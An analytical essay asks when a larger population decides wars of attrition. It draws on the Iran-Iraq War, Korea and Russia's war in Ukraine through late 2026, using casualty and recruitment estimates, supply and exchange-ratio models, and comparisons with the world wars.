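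By mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory. Iraq offered to withdraw and negotiate, but Iran refused and invaded Iraq in July. CSIS, a Washington research institute, says that Iran used more than five divisions of 12,000 to 15,000 men to try to capture Basra, Iraq's second city. The divisions had tanks and artillery but were mainly infantry, organized for frontal attacks. The Iran Chamber Society suggests that Iran's leaders were also waiting for a coup against Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. No coup came, and Iraqi troops behind earth walls and minefields stopped the attack.

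### How Iraq built the larger army

Iraq responded to the invasion by conscripting a much larger share of its people. By 1988 it had about a million men under arms, or 6 per cent of its population, while Iran had around 600,000, little more than 1 per cent. Both figures leave out part-time militia, but they show how far Iraq had overcome its disadvantage in population.

Iraq could not have paid for an army of this size by itself. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Gulf states lent it tens of billions of dollars because they feared an Iranian victory. More than a million foreigners, most of them Egyptian, worked in Iraq during the war, filling jobs that soldiers had left. The Soviet Union and France sold it weapons, often on credit. According to Small Wars Journal, Iraq imported three times as many arms as Iran after early 1983, including modern Soviet tanks and French fighter aircraft. Iran had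 more men to call up, but it struggled to buy weapons for those already serving.

Iraq also used chemical weapons, first to break up Iranian attacks and later in its own offensives. The weapons killed thousands of Iranians and frightened many more.

American analysts estimated that by February 1984 the war had killed 180,000 Iranians and 65,000 Iraqis, or 2.8 Iranians for each Iraqi. MERIP's *Chronicle of the Gulf War* (1984) says the Iranian figure is too high and the Iraqi figure too low, and puts the Iraqi dead at 75,000 to 80,000. The Iranian figure is even more doubtful, because Iran's own postwar count was only about 190,000 dead for all eight years. Relative to population, Iraq had to kill about three Iranians for each man it lost to break even, so even the American estimate implies that Iraq would have run out of men slightly sooner than Iran.

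### Basra in 1987 and the Iraqi victories of 1988

In January 1987 Iran made its largest attempt to take Basra. Iraq had flooded much of the ground east of the city and built several lines of defence behind the water. Iranian infantry broke through some of them and got within about ten miles of Basra, but Iraqi artillery and aircraft stopped them, and Iran ended the offensive in late February. Casualty estimates vary widely, but a typical one is 50,000 Iranian and 20,000 Iraqi dead and wounded, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Iran could have found another 50,000 men, but many of those it lost were experienced volunteers.

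Iran was finding it harder to replace the soldiers it lost. The CIA's *Iran's Ground Forces* estimates that the number of volunteers fell by at least 10 per cent a year from 1985. Large recruiting campaigns in the spring and winter of 1987 missed their targets. Religion and patriotism still led men to enlist, but less reliably, and the government depended more on conscription and coercion.

In April 1988 Iraq retook the Faw peninsula, which Iran had captured two years earlier, in less than two days. Iraq had greatly enlarged the Republican Guard, its best-trained force, and had rehearsed the attack in detail. The Iraqis outnumbered the defenders several times over and had far more artillery. They won three more large battles by mid-July, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that month.

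Iran was defeated partly because it was short of volunteers, but also because Iraq had about four times as many tanks, Iraqi missiles had driven many people out of Tehran, and the US Navy had sunk several Iranian ships in the Persian Gulf. But Iran's thinly held front made the Iraqi attacks much easier, even though Iran still had millions of men of military age outside its forces.

Each ratio in the table is the more populous side's figure divided by the less populous side's. The population figures and the Iranian and Iraqi troop figures are rounded.

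| Ratio | China and North Korea to South Korea and the United States | Iran to Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.3 | 3 |
| Troops in the theatre | 1.8–3.8 (spring 1951, all UN ground forces) | 1 (1980), 0.6 (1988) |
| Losses | 1.8–3.9 (whole war) | 1.8–2.8 (deaths to February 1984) |

The low figure for losses in Korea comes from StrategyPage's totals for all casualties, and the high figure comes from Anzac Portal's count of the dead. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many South and North Koreans died.

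### Three ways firepower offsets numbers

**Firepower can raise the exchange ratio above break-even.** Massed attackers lose heavily to artillery, as Lanchester's linear law implies, while defenders in bunkers are much harder to hurt. At Chipyong-ni the Chinese lost at least 12 men for each defender lost, far above the break-even ratio of 3.3 set by the two populations. The ratio for the whole war was much lower, because the Chinese also won battles and later fought from tunnels. Firepower made particular attacks ruinous in both the Korean War and the Iran-Iraq War, but there is no good evidence that it pushed either China or Iran past break-even overall.

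**It can prevent supply.** In Korea the UN did this by attacking roads, railways and trucks behind the front, as drones now do in Ukraine. Suppose that n soldiers each use c kilograms of supplies a day and set out with enough for d days, while s kilograms a day reach them from the rear. If they use more than they receive, they can keep attacking for

T = dcn / (cn − s) days.

Supply limits explain the Chinese failure in the spring of 1951 better than casualties do. If 250,000 soldiers each need 4 kilograms of supplies a day, they use 1,000 tons, and they can go on indefinitely if that much arrives every day. If air attacks cut deliveries to 200 tons a day, an army that started with a week's supplies runs out in just under nine days. An army of 500,000 carries twice as much but also uses twice as much, so with the same 200 tons arriving it runs out in less than eight days. More men can help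 an army break through before its supplies run out, but they cannot make the supplies last longer.

**Firepower can discourage recruits.** An army that relies on volunteers can use only the people in its manpower reserve who are willing to join. Suppose an army loses 90,000 men a year and 100,000 volunteer, so it grows slowly. If the number of volunteers then falls by 10 per cent a year, only 73,000 join three years later, and the army is shrinking by 17,000 a year even if the population is growing. Something like this happened to Iran after 1985, because of failed offensives and economic hardship as well as Iraqi firepower. China did not have this problem in Korea because its "People's Volunteers" were regular army units, and it could send fresh divisions whether or not their soldiers wanted to go. Iran could conscript men too, but conscripts were less willing to make the kind of attack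 its strategy depended on.

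## Is Russia's larger population winning the war in Ukraine?

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had about three and a half times Ukraine's population. By early December 2026 it held a fifth of the country but had almost stopped advancing. A senior NATO official, quoted in UNIAN's *Russia is losing 50,000 troops every month* (2026), put Russia's gains for the year at about 120 square kilometres, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 in 2025.

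Russia lost ground in some months. CSIS estimates in the same report that Russia had a net loss of about 400 square kilometres in April and May. According to Legalov, in *Отрицательный рост*, the mapping project Black Bird Group calculated a net Russian loss of 189 square kilometres in September. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War's figures for that month. Russian troops took or consolidated 197 square kilometres, but Ukrainian advances elsewhere reduced the net gain to just under 20.

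A front line that hardly moves, like the one in Ukraine or the Western Front for most of 1916 and 1917, doesn't reliably show which side's manpower reserve is shrinking faster.

### Two populations and two armies

Russia had about 144 million people in 2025. Ukraine had about 41 million before the invasion, but millions have since fled abroad or come under occupation, and perhaps 30 million remain in the territory Kyiv controls. Russia's advantage is therefore closer to 5 to 1 than to the 3.5 to 1 implied by Ukraine's prewar population. If reserves and yearly intake are in the same proportion, the break-even exchange ratio, at which both sides would run down their manpower at the same rate, is a little under 5 Russian losses per Ukrainian loss.

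Janis Kluge, an economist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, estimated the size of the Russian force from its pay. Russia pays each mobilized soldier in the war an extra 158,000 roubles a month from its federal budget, and each contract soldier an extra 15,000. In *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine* (2026), Kluge divided the total spent on each payment by the amount per soldier.

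| Yearly average | Mobilized men | Contract soldiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (contract soldiers from April) | 293,000 | 230,000 | 524,000 |
| 2024 | 246,000 | 421,000 | 667,000 |
| 2025 | 169,000 | 555,000 | 723,000 |

The totals include some men recovering from minor injuries. They are close to other estimates, including one of 721,300 that Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave in June 2026.

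Ukraine's army is larger than the Russian force fighting it, though smaller than Russia's armed forces as a whole. President Zelensky put Ukraine's army at 880,000 in January 2025. But that figure includes troops across the whole country, including those assigned to air defence, training and the border with Belarus, and the infantry is badly short of men. By 2025 many front-line positions held only two or three soldiers and were several hundred metres apart.

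Ukraine relies on conscription. It lowered the minimum age from 27 to 25 in April 2024 and spent 2025 resisting American pressure to lower it further, to 18. Ukrainians in their early twenties are an unusually small generation, and the government wants enough of them to survive to rebuild the country. It has instead offered large bonuses to volunteers aged 18 to 24.

Many Ukrainian men avoid military service or leave without permission. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for about 2 million men who had evaded the draft. *More Than 700,000 Russian Soldiers Killed In Ukraine War* (Eckel, 2026) notes that recruiters' heavy-handed methods have outraged many Ukrainians, who call the practice of forcing men into minibuses "busification".

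### Why Russia pays for soldiers

Russia has ordered only one mobilization in this war, of about 300,000 men in September 2022. According to UNN's *Russia loses 6,000 more troops every month than it manages to recruit* (2026), Western officials think around a million Russians left the country afterwards, many of them highly skilled. Since 2023 Russia has relied mainly on volunteers, who sign a contract for a bonus and high pay.

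Russia is paying more for fewer volunteers. Glavcom's *Регіон із найбільшими втратами першим у РФ визнав дефіцит новобранців* (2026) gives Kluge's estimates for the first nine months of the year. Russia recruited 263,000 contract soldiers, about 10 per cent fewer than the 292,000 in the same months of 2025, while the average cost of each rose from about 1.4 million roubles to 1.9 million. These figures imply that the total cost rose by about 22 per cent, from 410 billion roubles to roughly 500 billion.

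Much of the money comes from regional governments, which have recruitment quotas to meet and are running out of funds. Mordovia, a small region south-east of Moscow, raised its bonus to 3 million roubles on 18 August 2026 and cut it to 800,000 by 15 September, as The Insider's *Russian regions are cutting back on bonus payments for contract soldiers* (2026) reports. Irkutsk also cut its bonus in September but offered middlemen up to 1.5 million roubles for each foreigner they brought in. In *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026* (2026), Kluge reports that Volgograd cancelled a youth festival to pay for bonuses and that several regions cut their payments to the families of dead soldiers. Bashkortostan cut its payment to families from 2 million roubles to 100,000 in about a year. Families still get more than 10 million roubles from the federal government.

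A region may cut its budget for recruitment bonuses even when it still wants recruits. In November 2026 Bashkortostan cut its bonus fund by a billion roubles because, it said, fewer citizens were signing contracts. Glavcom says no other region had admitted this in an official document.

Officials also use force. *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers* (Eckel, 2026) describes how men in civilian clothes seized a 63-year-old pastry chef during a walk in Penza in September. Staff at a recruiting station pressured him into signing a contract, and by dawn he was 600 kilometres away on the road to Ukraine.

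### How to count recruits from a budget

Russia's federal government pays each new contract soldier a bonus of 400,000 roubles, and it spent 28.5 billion roubles on these bonuses in the first quarter of 2026. *Federal budget data shows 71,216 new contract soldiers in Q1 2026* (Kluge, 2026) divides this spending by the bonus to calculate the number of recruits. The same method gives 89,601 for the first quarter of 2025.

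Regional budgets provide a second estimate of recruitment. In *Russian recruitment fell by 20% in Q1/2026* (2026), Kluge scaled up spending in 40 regions, which have 47 per cent of Russia's population, to the whole country. This method is unreliable for a few weeks after a region changes its bonus, because nobody outside the government knows how many payments were at the old rate. Kluge therefore checked the trend in regions that had kept the same bonus for nine months. The regional estimate for the first quarter was 70,500 recruits, almost the same as the federal one.

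The October figures in the table come from Infobae's *Rusia pierde más tropas de las que recluta* (2026), which also uses Kluge's estimates.

| Period | Budget | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | federal | 89,601 | 71,216 | −21% |
| January–June | federal | 127,500 | 131,300 | +3% |
| January–August | regional | 260,000 | 234,000 | −10% |
| October | regional | 38,000 | 34,000 | −11% |

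Regional data indicate that Russian recruitment fell to about 800 men a day early in 2026, then recovered to about 1,000 by April and May and stayed near that level over the summer, still about a tenth lower than in 2025. The federal payment figures for January to June would suggest that recruitment had risen, but a few months' spending is a poor measure of how many men signed in those months because payments are seasonal. In 2025 the government paid nearly twice as many bonuses in the second half of the year as in the first.

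Official recruitment totals are higher than estimates based on the federal budget. The government claimed 422,704 contracts for 2025, while the budget paid for 364,000. Defence24's *They're losing more than they're recruiting* (2026) reports that a deputy defence minister claimed 365,000 for 2026 by 18 November, when Kluge's budget-based estimate was 315,000. In both years the budget figure was about 14 per cent lower. Late payments may explain part of the gap, and officials also have a reason to report that they are meeting their targets.

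Even the budget figures overstate the number of new men, because they include bonuses paid to mobilized soldiers who were already in the army. Russia has pressed these soldiers to sign contracts, and in the Irkutsk region they made up 10 to 20 per cent of new contract soldiers in 2025.

### How many Russians have died?

The Russian government keeps its war dead secret, so journalists have had to count them indirectly. In November 2026 two groups of hackers announced that they had broken into Rosstat, the state statistics agency, and they gave its death records to several news organizations. Rosstat denied that the hackers had obtained its data. Two independent Russian outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, studied the files together and concluded that they were genuine.

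The first files contained 29.7 million records and the second batch 15 million, but most deaths appeared several times because officials had corrected or completed the entries. According to Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026), the journalists kept the latest version of each record, which left 11,658,178 deaths from all causes, most of them since the start of 2021. They checked the records, which have no names, against their own list of dead soldiers, the national register of inheritance cases, court rulings and statistics that Rosstat had already published.

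The number of confirmed names in the table comes from The Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026).

| Count | Russian military dead | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| Names confirmed by Mediazona, the BBC and volunteers | 285,881 | early November 2026 |
| Deaths registered by the state | at least 490,000 | end of September 2026 |
| Estimate including the missing | about 700,000 | end of September 2026 |

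The last figure depends on how many missing soldiers are dead. Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 missing men since 2023 and found that fewer than 10 per cent later turned out to be alive, so it is reasonable to count most of them as dead. But the full estimate exceeds the registered deaths by about 210,000, so it must also include men whom nobody has yet documented as missing.

Deaths from the past year are the hardest to estimate, because registration has slowed. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the share of late registrations has grown sharply since 2024 and is still rising. Suppose the authorities have registered 6,000 of the soldiers who died in a certain month. If they usually register 60 per cent of deaths by this point, the true number is 10,000. If they now register only 50 per cent, the true number is 12,000. A wrong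 guess about this percentage has a larger effect for more recent months, because a smaller share of their deaths has been registered.

Other estimates support a total well above half a million. Dutch military intelligence put Russia's dead at more than 500,000 by the end of 2025, and the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency gave a similar figure in May 2026. Kluge's figures for early 2026 are lower, with payments to families in 17 regions suggesting about 9,000 deaths a month across Russia. But families cannot normally claim until the state accepts that a soldier is dead, and some of the payments were probably for men killed in earlier years.

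### Ukraine's losses

Ukraine publishes no regular casualty figures. Zelensky said in February 2026 that 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, but this figure excludes a large number of missing men. UALosses, a volunteer project that collects names from obituaries and other public notices, had listed about 170,000 soldiers by the start of 2026, roughly half of them dead and half missing. It counts only publicly reported losses, so the true number is probably higher, although some of the missing are prisoners.

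Eckel says CSIS puts Ukraine's "permanent" losses, meaning the dead and seriously wounded, at about 600,000. That figure may be too high. In January 2026, CSIS put all Ukrainian killed, wounded and missing at 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead, and many of the wounded would have returned to duty.

The exchange ratio varies greatly with the choice of estimates. All the figures below cover the war to about the end of 2025.

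| What is compared | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent losses (Dutch intelligence; CSIS as Eckel reports it) | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 2 |
| Dead (CSIS for both sides) | 325,000 | 100,000–140,000 | 2.3–3.3 |
| Dead, and Ukraine's missing (Dutch intelligence; UALosses) | over 500,000 | 170,000 | about 3 |
| Dead (Dutch intelligence; CSIS) | over 500,000 | 100,000–140,000 | 3.6–5 |

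The bottom row is the least reliable because it combines a high estimate for Russia with a cautious one for Ukraine. If CSIS undercounted the Russian dead, it may have undercounted the Ukrainian dead too. The other ratios are all well below the break-even ratio of almost 5. Ukraine has probably killed two or three Russians for every soldier it has lost. At that ratio, it would still run out of men before Russia if both could draw on their whole populations.

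### How drones changed attrition

Small drones now watch and attack almost everything that moves near the front. CSIS describes a strip about 20 kilometres wide along the front line that is saturated with them, in addition to minefields and several lines of fortifications. A column of vehicles has little chance of crossing it unseen. Russian infantry usually advance on foot in very small groups, slip between Ukrainian positions and try to hide until others join them. They sometimes take a village this way, but they can seldom gather enough men and vehicles to break through and keep going. Russia's larger numbers let it attack more often, but not with a much larger force at one time.

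Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones and other uncrewed weapons, claimed to have hit 16,800 Russians in October 2026, killing nearly 8,000 of them. That is 31 per cent of the Russian casualties Ukraine claimed for the month. Other Ukrainian units fly drones too, so the total share caused by drones is much higher, and officials commonly put it at 70 to 80 per cent in 2025. Most attack drones still need a human pilot, though software is taking over parts of the job.

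Drones also make it harder to rescue the wounded. An evacuation vehicle is as visible as a tank, and stretcher-bearers can come under attack for hours. The Kyiv Independent reports that it is often impossible to recover even the bodies of Russian assault troops. By Ukraine's count, Russia had about 1.54 million casualties by the end of September 2026. If 700,000 of them were dead, Russia had little more than one soldier wounded for each one killed, instead of the usual two or three.

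Suppose an army suffers 40,000 casualties a month and 70 per cent of its wounded return to duty, about the rate the Red Army achieved. If a quarter of the casualties die, the army permanently loses 10,000 dead and 9,000 disabled. If half of them die, it loses 20,000 dead and 6,000 disabled. It then needs 26,000 recruits a month instead of 19,000 for the same number of casualties.

Infobae cites Ukrainian statistics showing that deaths make up 60 to 70 per cent of Russian losses. That is hard to reconcile with the total of 700,000, which implies about 46 per cent for the whole war, although the share has probably risen. Drone operators may also miss wounded men who reach cover. In the drone branch's own figures, deaths were a little under half of losses in September and October.

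Ukraine has made attrition an explicit goal. In January 2026 Fedorov set a target of 50,000 Russian losses a month, far more than Russia was recruiting. Monthly losses claimed by Ukraine's General Staff passed that number for the first time in October, at 54,400, and reached 68,104 in November, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026). Drones contributed to the increase, but the 1st Azov Corps said losses had risen in its sector because the Russians had begun using more armoured vehicles.

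### Is Russia losing men faster than it recruits them?

In August 2026, Western officials told The Guardian that Russia was losing about 6,000 more men a month than it recruited. They estimated recruitment at about 1,000 men a day, which agrees with Kluge's estimate (Walker 2026, *Russia ‘losing 6,000 more troops in Ukraine each month’*). In early December, the NATO official quoted by UNIAN put Russian losses in 2026 at 455,000 and recruits at 415,000.

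The NATO official's figures for Russian losses and recruits cannot simply be subtracted from each other. Ukraine's General Staff counted 449,404 Russians killed, wounded or missing by the end of November, almost the same as the official's 455,000. If his figure also includes the wounded, many of the wounded have returned to their units. His figure for recruits is also high, since it exceeds even what the Russian government claimed two weeks earlier.

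Kluge's pay data give a better measure of permanent losses before 2026. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025 Russia paid for 385,160 new contracts, but the number of contract soldiers grew by only 134,072. About 251,000 must have left, or 21,000 a month. Most were probably dead or badly wounded, although deserters and men transferred out of Ukraine would also disappear from the payroll. The number of mobilized men fell by another 78,000. Some of them had signed contracts, but even if all of them were losses, the total would be about 27,000 a month. Russia was recruiting about 32,000 a month, so its army was still growing.

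The next table makes a similar calculation for 2026. It starts with the General Staff's count of Russian casualties, assumes that 46 per cent of them died, and shows the results if 70 or 50 per cent of the wounded return. The recruitment figures are Kluge's estimates, and the November figure assumes that the rate of about 1,000 a day in the first half of the month continued.

| 2026 | Claimed casualties | Recruits | Change in the army if 70% return | Change if 50% return |
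|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–August (monthly average) | 35,100 | 29,250 | +7,500 | +3,700 |
| September | 46,200 | 29,900 | +1,300 | −3,700 |
| October | 54,400 | 34,000 | +300 | −5,600 |
| November | 68,104 | 30,000 | −12,200 | −19,600 |

On these assumptions, Russia was replacing its losses for most of the year and began to fall behind in the autumn. A shortfall of 6,000 a month is plausible for October if only half the wounded return, but these figures don't support it for the summer. The officials may have had better information about who returned, or may have assumed more deaths.

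Errors in the casualty or recruitment figures could change this result. Ukraine has an incentive to report high Russian casualties, and Infobae notes that only about 41,000 of the October total were visually confirmed in Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield information system. With that lower figure, the Russian army would still have grown in October. The Russian government's recruitment claims would add almost 5,000 men a month, enough to cover most of October's shortfall but far too few to cover November's.

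Kluge thinks recruitment is more likely to have slowed because of a real shortage than because Russia had enough men, although the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, claimed in spring 2026 that recruitment was ahead of plan. Kluge cites common reports of pressure on recruits and a record-high average regional bonus, which a government would have little reason to raise if it had all the soldiers it wanted.

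### Large reserves that are costly to use

Russia is far from running out of people. About 1.7 million children were born there in 2008, so more than 800,000 men reached eighteen in 2026. Even 36,000 permanent losses a month would total 432,000 a year, about half the number of men turning eighteen, so the reserve would not shrink.

Ukraine is more constrained. About 510,000 children were born there in 2008, and many of the boys now live abroad or under occupation. Many Ukrainian men are still outside the army, but most are evading the draft, too young for conscription or doing necessary work. Ukraine also depends on allies for weapons and money, as Iraq did. Western officials think Putin is counting on that support weakening before Russia has to stop fighting.

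Dara Massicot, an expert on the Russian army at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Eckel in autumn 2026 that Russia's existing sources of men were enough and that it faced no emergency like that of summer 2022. Her colleague Michael Kofman was more pessimistic. Antena 3's *Recrutările în armata lui Putin scad cu 11%* (2026) quotes his warning that, without more recruits or a mobilization, the army will start to run down. Its offensives might stop, and in time it could become vulnerable to Ukrainian attacks.

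Russia's economy also needs the men. Nigel Gould-Davies of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told CNN in June 2026 that Russia had the worst labour shortage in its history, and that this was the first war in which the Russian state had paid its citizens to fight rather than forcing them (*Russia’s overwhelming manpower advantage against Ukraine is starting to wane*, 2026). Higher army bonuses draw workers away from employers, who then have to raise wages to keep the rest, which makes the army's offer less attractive.

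The Kremlin could avoid bidding for recruits by ordering another mobilization. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's recruitment ads for foreign fighters surge* reports that a law of November 2025 could allow Russia to call up as many as 2 million reservists. Mobilizing 300,000 men, as Russia did in 2022, would cover a shortfall like November's for 15 to 25 months. But Western officials doubt that the army has enough officers and equipment to train so many at once, and the NATO official expected the mobilized men to be inexperienced and poorly motivated. In early December 2026, NATO believed that Russia was preparing for a large mobilization but had not yet decided to order one.

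## Under what conditions do numbers decide?

The wars described so far suggest five conditions that a state must meet before a larger population can win a war for it:

- The war lasts a long time.
- The larger side avoids a knockout in the early campaigns.
- The two sides' weapons are similar enough to keep the exchange ratio below break-even.
- The larger side has industry or allies that can equip its men.
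- Its government can keep drawing on them.

In the table, the more populous side comes first, and a dash means that the war ended too soon to test the condition.

| War | Long war | No early knockout | Exchange ratio below break-even | Men equipped | Government kept drawing on them | Result for the larger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China – Japan, 1894–95 | no | no | – | – | – | lost |
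| Union – Confederacy, 1861–65 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | won |
| Russia – Germany and Austria-Hungary, 1914–17 | yes | yes | unclear | partly | no | lost |
| France, Britain and the US – Germany, 1914–18 | yes | yes | borderline until 1917, then yes | yes | yes | won |
| Soviet Union – Germany, 1941–45 | yes | yes, barely | no in 1941–42, yes by 1944 | yes, with American aid | yes | won |
| China and North Korea – South Korea and the US, 1950–53 | yes | yes | unclear | no in 1951, better later | yes | draw |
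| Iran – Iraq, 1980–88 | yes | yes | probably | no | less each year | draw |
| Russia – Ukraine, from 2022 | yes | yes | probably | mostly | yes, at rising cost | undecided |

The larger side won the three wars in which it eventually met every condition. It lost or drew the four finished wars in which it clearly failed to meet at least one condition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conditions come from the same wars they are supposed to explain.

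### Why each condition matters

A short war ends before a government can train most of its reserve. China's defeat in 1894–95 is the clearest case. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the Second World War into two phases at about the end of 1941. Until then, Germany and Japan beat richer enemies through surprise, speed and skill. Afterwards it became a war of attrition, and the size of economies and populations mattered more.

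A quick defeat can make even a large reserve useless. The best test is the German attack in the west in May 1940. Germany had about 0.8 times the iron and steel output, 0.9 times the troops and 0.8 times the population of Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands combined (Desch 2002, *Democracy and Victory*). It defeated France in six weeks, too quickly for the other 600 million people in the British and French empires to help. The Soviet Union survived much heavier losses in 1941 partly because it had room to retreat.

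A state cannot stay above the break-even exchange ratio forever, but the Soviet Union survived well above it for a year or two. Among industrial enemies, large gaps in weapon quality seldom lasted, because each side responded to the other's designs. In Harrison's example, the Germans met better Soviet tanks in 1941 and had better ones of their own by 1943, and Soviet designers then had to catch up.

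The Korean War is the best test of unequal weapons, and even there American firepower did not bring China close to running out of men. No populous state in the table clearly lost because inferior weapons made its losses outweigh its advantage in manpower.

The Iran-Iraq War is the best test of whether an advantage in manpower depends on equipment. Iran had three times Iraq's population but ended the war with the smaller army, partly because Iraq could import far more weapons. China's war with Japan from 1937 had a similar result. China had about three times as many people as Japan and its colonies, but less than half the income per head. According to Harrison, China's economy disintegrated under attack, and the country escaped immediate destruction only because it was too large for Japan to absorb.

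The best comparison for the last condition is between Russia in 1917 and the Soviet Union in 1941–42. Germany attacked both, and both lost millions of men, but only the Soviet government could keep its army fighting. Much else had changed by 1941, so the comparison shows that this condition matters but not what creates it.

### Population or economic weight?

The main rival explanation is that richer coalitions won these wars and merely happened to have more people. The table, from *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004), gives the ratios of the Allied great powers' prewar population and output to those of their enemies. It leaves out colonies and smaller allies.

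| Allies divided by enemies | Population | Output | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, November 1914 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| First World War, November 1918 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Second World War, 1938 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Second World War, 1942 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The First World War rows come close to an experiment on whether population or output matters more. In 1917 the United States joined the Allies and Russia dropped out, so the Allied advantage in population shrank while the advantage in output grew. Germany lost the following year, as would be expected if output mattered more. But Russia had never been able to use much of its population, whereas the United States sent two million men to France. The Allies may therefore have gained usable manpower even though their total population fell.

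The colonies are better evidence against simply counting people. Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had about 380 million people, eight times as many as Britain, but produced only about as much as Britain did. Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, explain that Britain could use little of these resources because the colonies were far from the fighting, their governments could not easily tax them, and most of their output went to keeping their own people alive.

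Poor countries also raised fewer soldiers from the same number of men. Broadberry and Harrison compared the share of men aged 15 to 49 that 18 countries and the French colonies mobilized during the First World War. Their equation is

share mobilized = 0.0685 + 0.0773 × income per head (in thousands of dollars) + 0.0999 × years at war − 0.2733 × distance,

where distance is 0 for states at the front, 1 for Britain and Portugal, and 2 for countries outside Europe and the Near East. It accounts for 91 per cent of the variation. For a front-line country that fought for four years, it gives a share of 58 per cent at an income of $1,500 a head and 74 per cent at $3,500. The poorer country would need about 27 per cent more men of that age to raise an equally large army. Its soldiers would also have fewer weapons each.

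The difference came mainly from farming. British and American farmers grew more when the war raised prices. In Austria, Germany and Russia, low fixed prices and a lack of goods to buy gave peasants little reason to sell their food. Broadberry and Harrison compare these peasants to a neutral country that trades only when the terms suit it. Before 1914 many observers had wrongly expected Russia's peasants to be an advantage, because they could feed themselves while Britain starved.

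The historian Richard Overy objected that Harrison's earlier work left out morale, politics and organization. Broadberry and Harrison reply that both sides worked hard to repair such weaknesses after a defeat, and succeeded as far as their resources allowed. Their example is the German offensive of March 1918, when hungry soldiers stopped advancing to eat the supplies they found in Allied trenches. Harrison counts few outright failures of morale in the two world wars: Russia's army in 1917, France's in 1940 and Italy's in 1941. This is a good answer for long wars between rich coalitions, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the equation explains how many men each state raised, not which side won.

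In the Second World War, the Allies' lead in weapons was larger than their lead in men. The Allies had 1.4 times as many combatant-years as the Axis (a combatant-year is one person in the forces for one year), but they built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft, 2.9 times as many guns and 4.3 times as many armoured vehicles. Harrison also finds that the output of the Allied great powers rose from twice that of their enemies in 1941 to 3.3 times in 1944. Most of that rise came from the United States, whose output grew by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*.

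Economic weight explains much less about the eastern front. The Soviet Union had more than twice Germany's population but only 40 per cent of its income per head, so the two economies were about the same size in 1938. By 1942 the German economy was substantially larger. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union should have lost that year on size and development alone. He credits its survival to the command economy, which armed Soviet soldiers on land and in the air as heavily as countries two or three times as rich armed theirs. He doesn't think it was unusually good at finding men, and he calls Russia's limitless supply of people a myth.

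Even so, Soviet output could not have replaced the soldiers. If the Soviet Union had had only Germany's population, its irrecoverable losses of 1941 and 1942 would have equalled about 40 per cent of its men of military age.

Niall Ferguson goes further than Harrison. According to VoxEU's *The role of economic factors*, he thinks the Allies' size in 1914 made their victory in the First World War inevitable, and that they took so long only because they wasted their advantage. He underrates how hard it was to use that size, since so many of the Allies' people were poor and lived far from the front.

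Economic weight better explains the victories of the two coalitions as a whole. Population mattered more on the eastern front, where it allowed the poorer side to survive defeats that its economy could not make up for. The American Civil War does not show which factor mattered more, because the Union had most of the people and most of the industry.

### Did air and sea power matter more than armies?

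The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that the land battles of the Second World War mattered much less than people think. Germany and Japan put most of their arms production into aircraft, ships and other equipment for air and naval warfare. Even the great tank battles destroyed only a small part of what German factories could build in a few months. British and American aircraft and ships did far more damage by bombing factories and fuel plants and by sinking cargo ships. O'Brien estimates that the Allies destroyed more than half of the Axis's equipment before it reached a battlefield. If he is right, Soviet manpower contributed less to Germany's defeat than American and British factories did.

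Japan fits this argument best. Harrison attributes the failure of its war economy largely to blockade and the loss of imports. When Japan surrendered in 1945 it still had millions of soldiers, and the Americans had never had to fight most of them.

Germany fits less well because of the timing. In 1942 Allied bombing was still doing relatively little damage, and Harrison says Germany could send nearly all its military resources to the Soviet Union. The Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow and surrounded one of their armies at Stalingrad before the bombing reached its full scale.

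The cost of weapons is a poor measure of what each front contributed. A submarine costs more than the rifles of several infantry divisions but cannot hold a trench. More aircraft would have helped the German infantry in the east but would not have replaced its missing men.

The two efforts also depended on each other. Germany could not use the fighters and anti-aircraft guns defending its cities to support the army in Russia, or its divisions in Russia to defend France. O'Brien explains well why Germany was short of aircraft and fuel in the last two years of the war, but he is less convincing on why it failed to win in the first two years of its war with the Soviet Union.

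### What the statistical studies found

Few statistical studies test manpower reserves directly. The closest deal with how long wars last and who wins them.

*The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (Bennett and Stam, 1996) used hazard analysis to estimate how likely a war is to end soon, given how long it has already lasted. It found that strategy, terrain and military capabilities affected the length of wars more than the type of government did, and that mobilization had little effect on average. It also found no duration dependence, meaning that wars did not become more or less likely to end simply because they had gone on longer. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009) corrected errors in the reported accuracy but found that the model still predicted clearly better than a simple guess.

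A war's chance of ending soon does not depend on how long it has lasted, which counts against exhaustion as a common way for wars to end. If armies often ran out of men, a war in its fourth year should be more likely to end soon than a war in its first. But most interstate wars are short, so a few long industrial wars could follow a different pattern without changing the average much.

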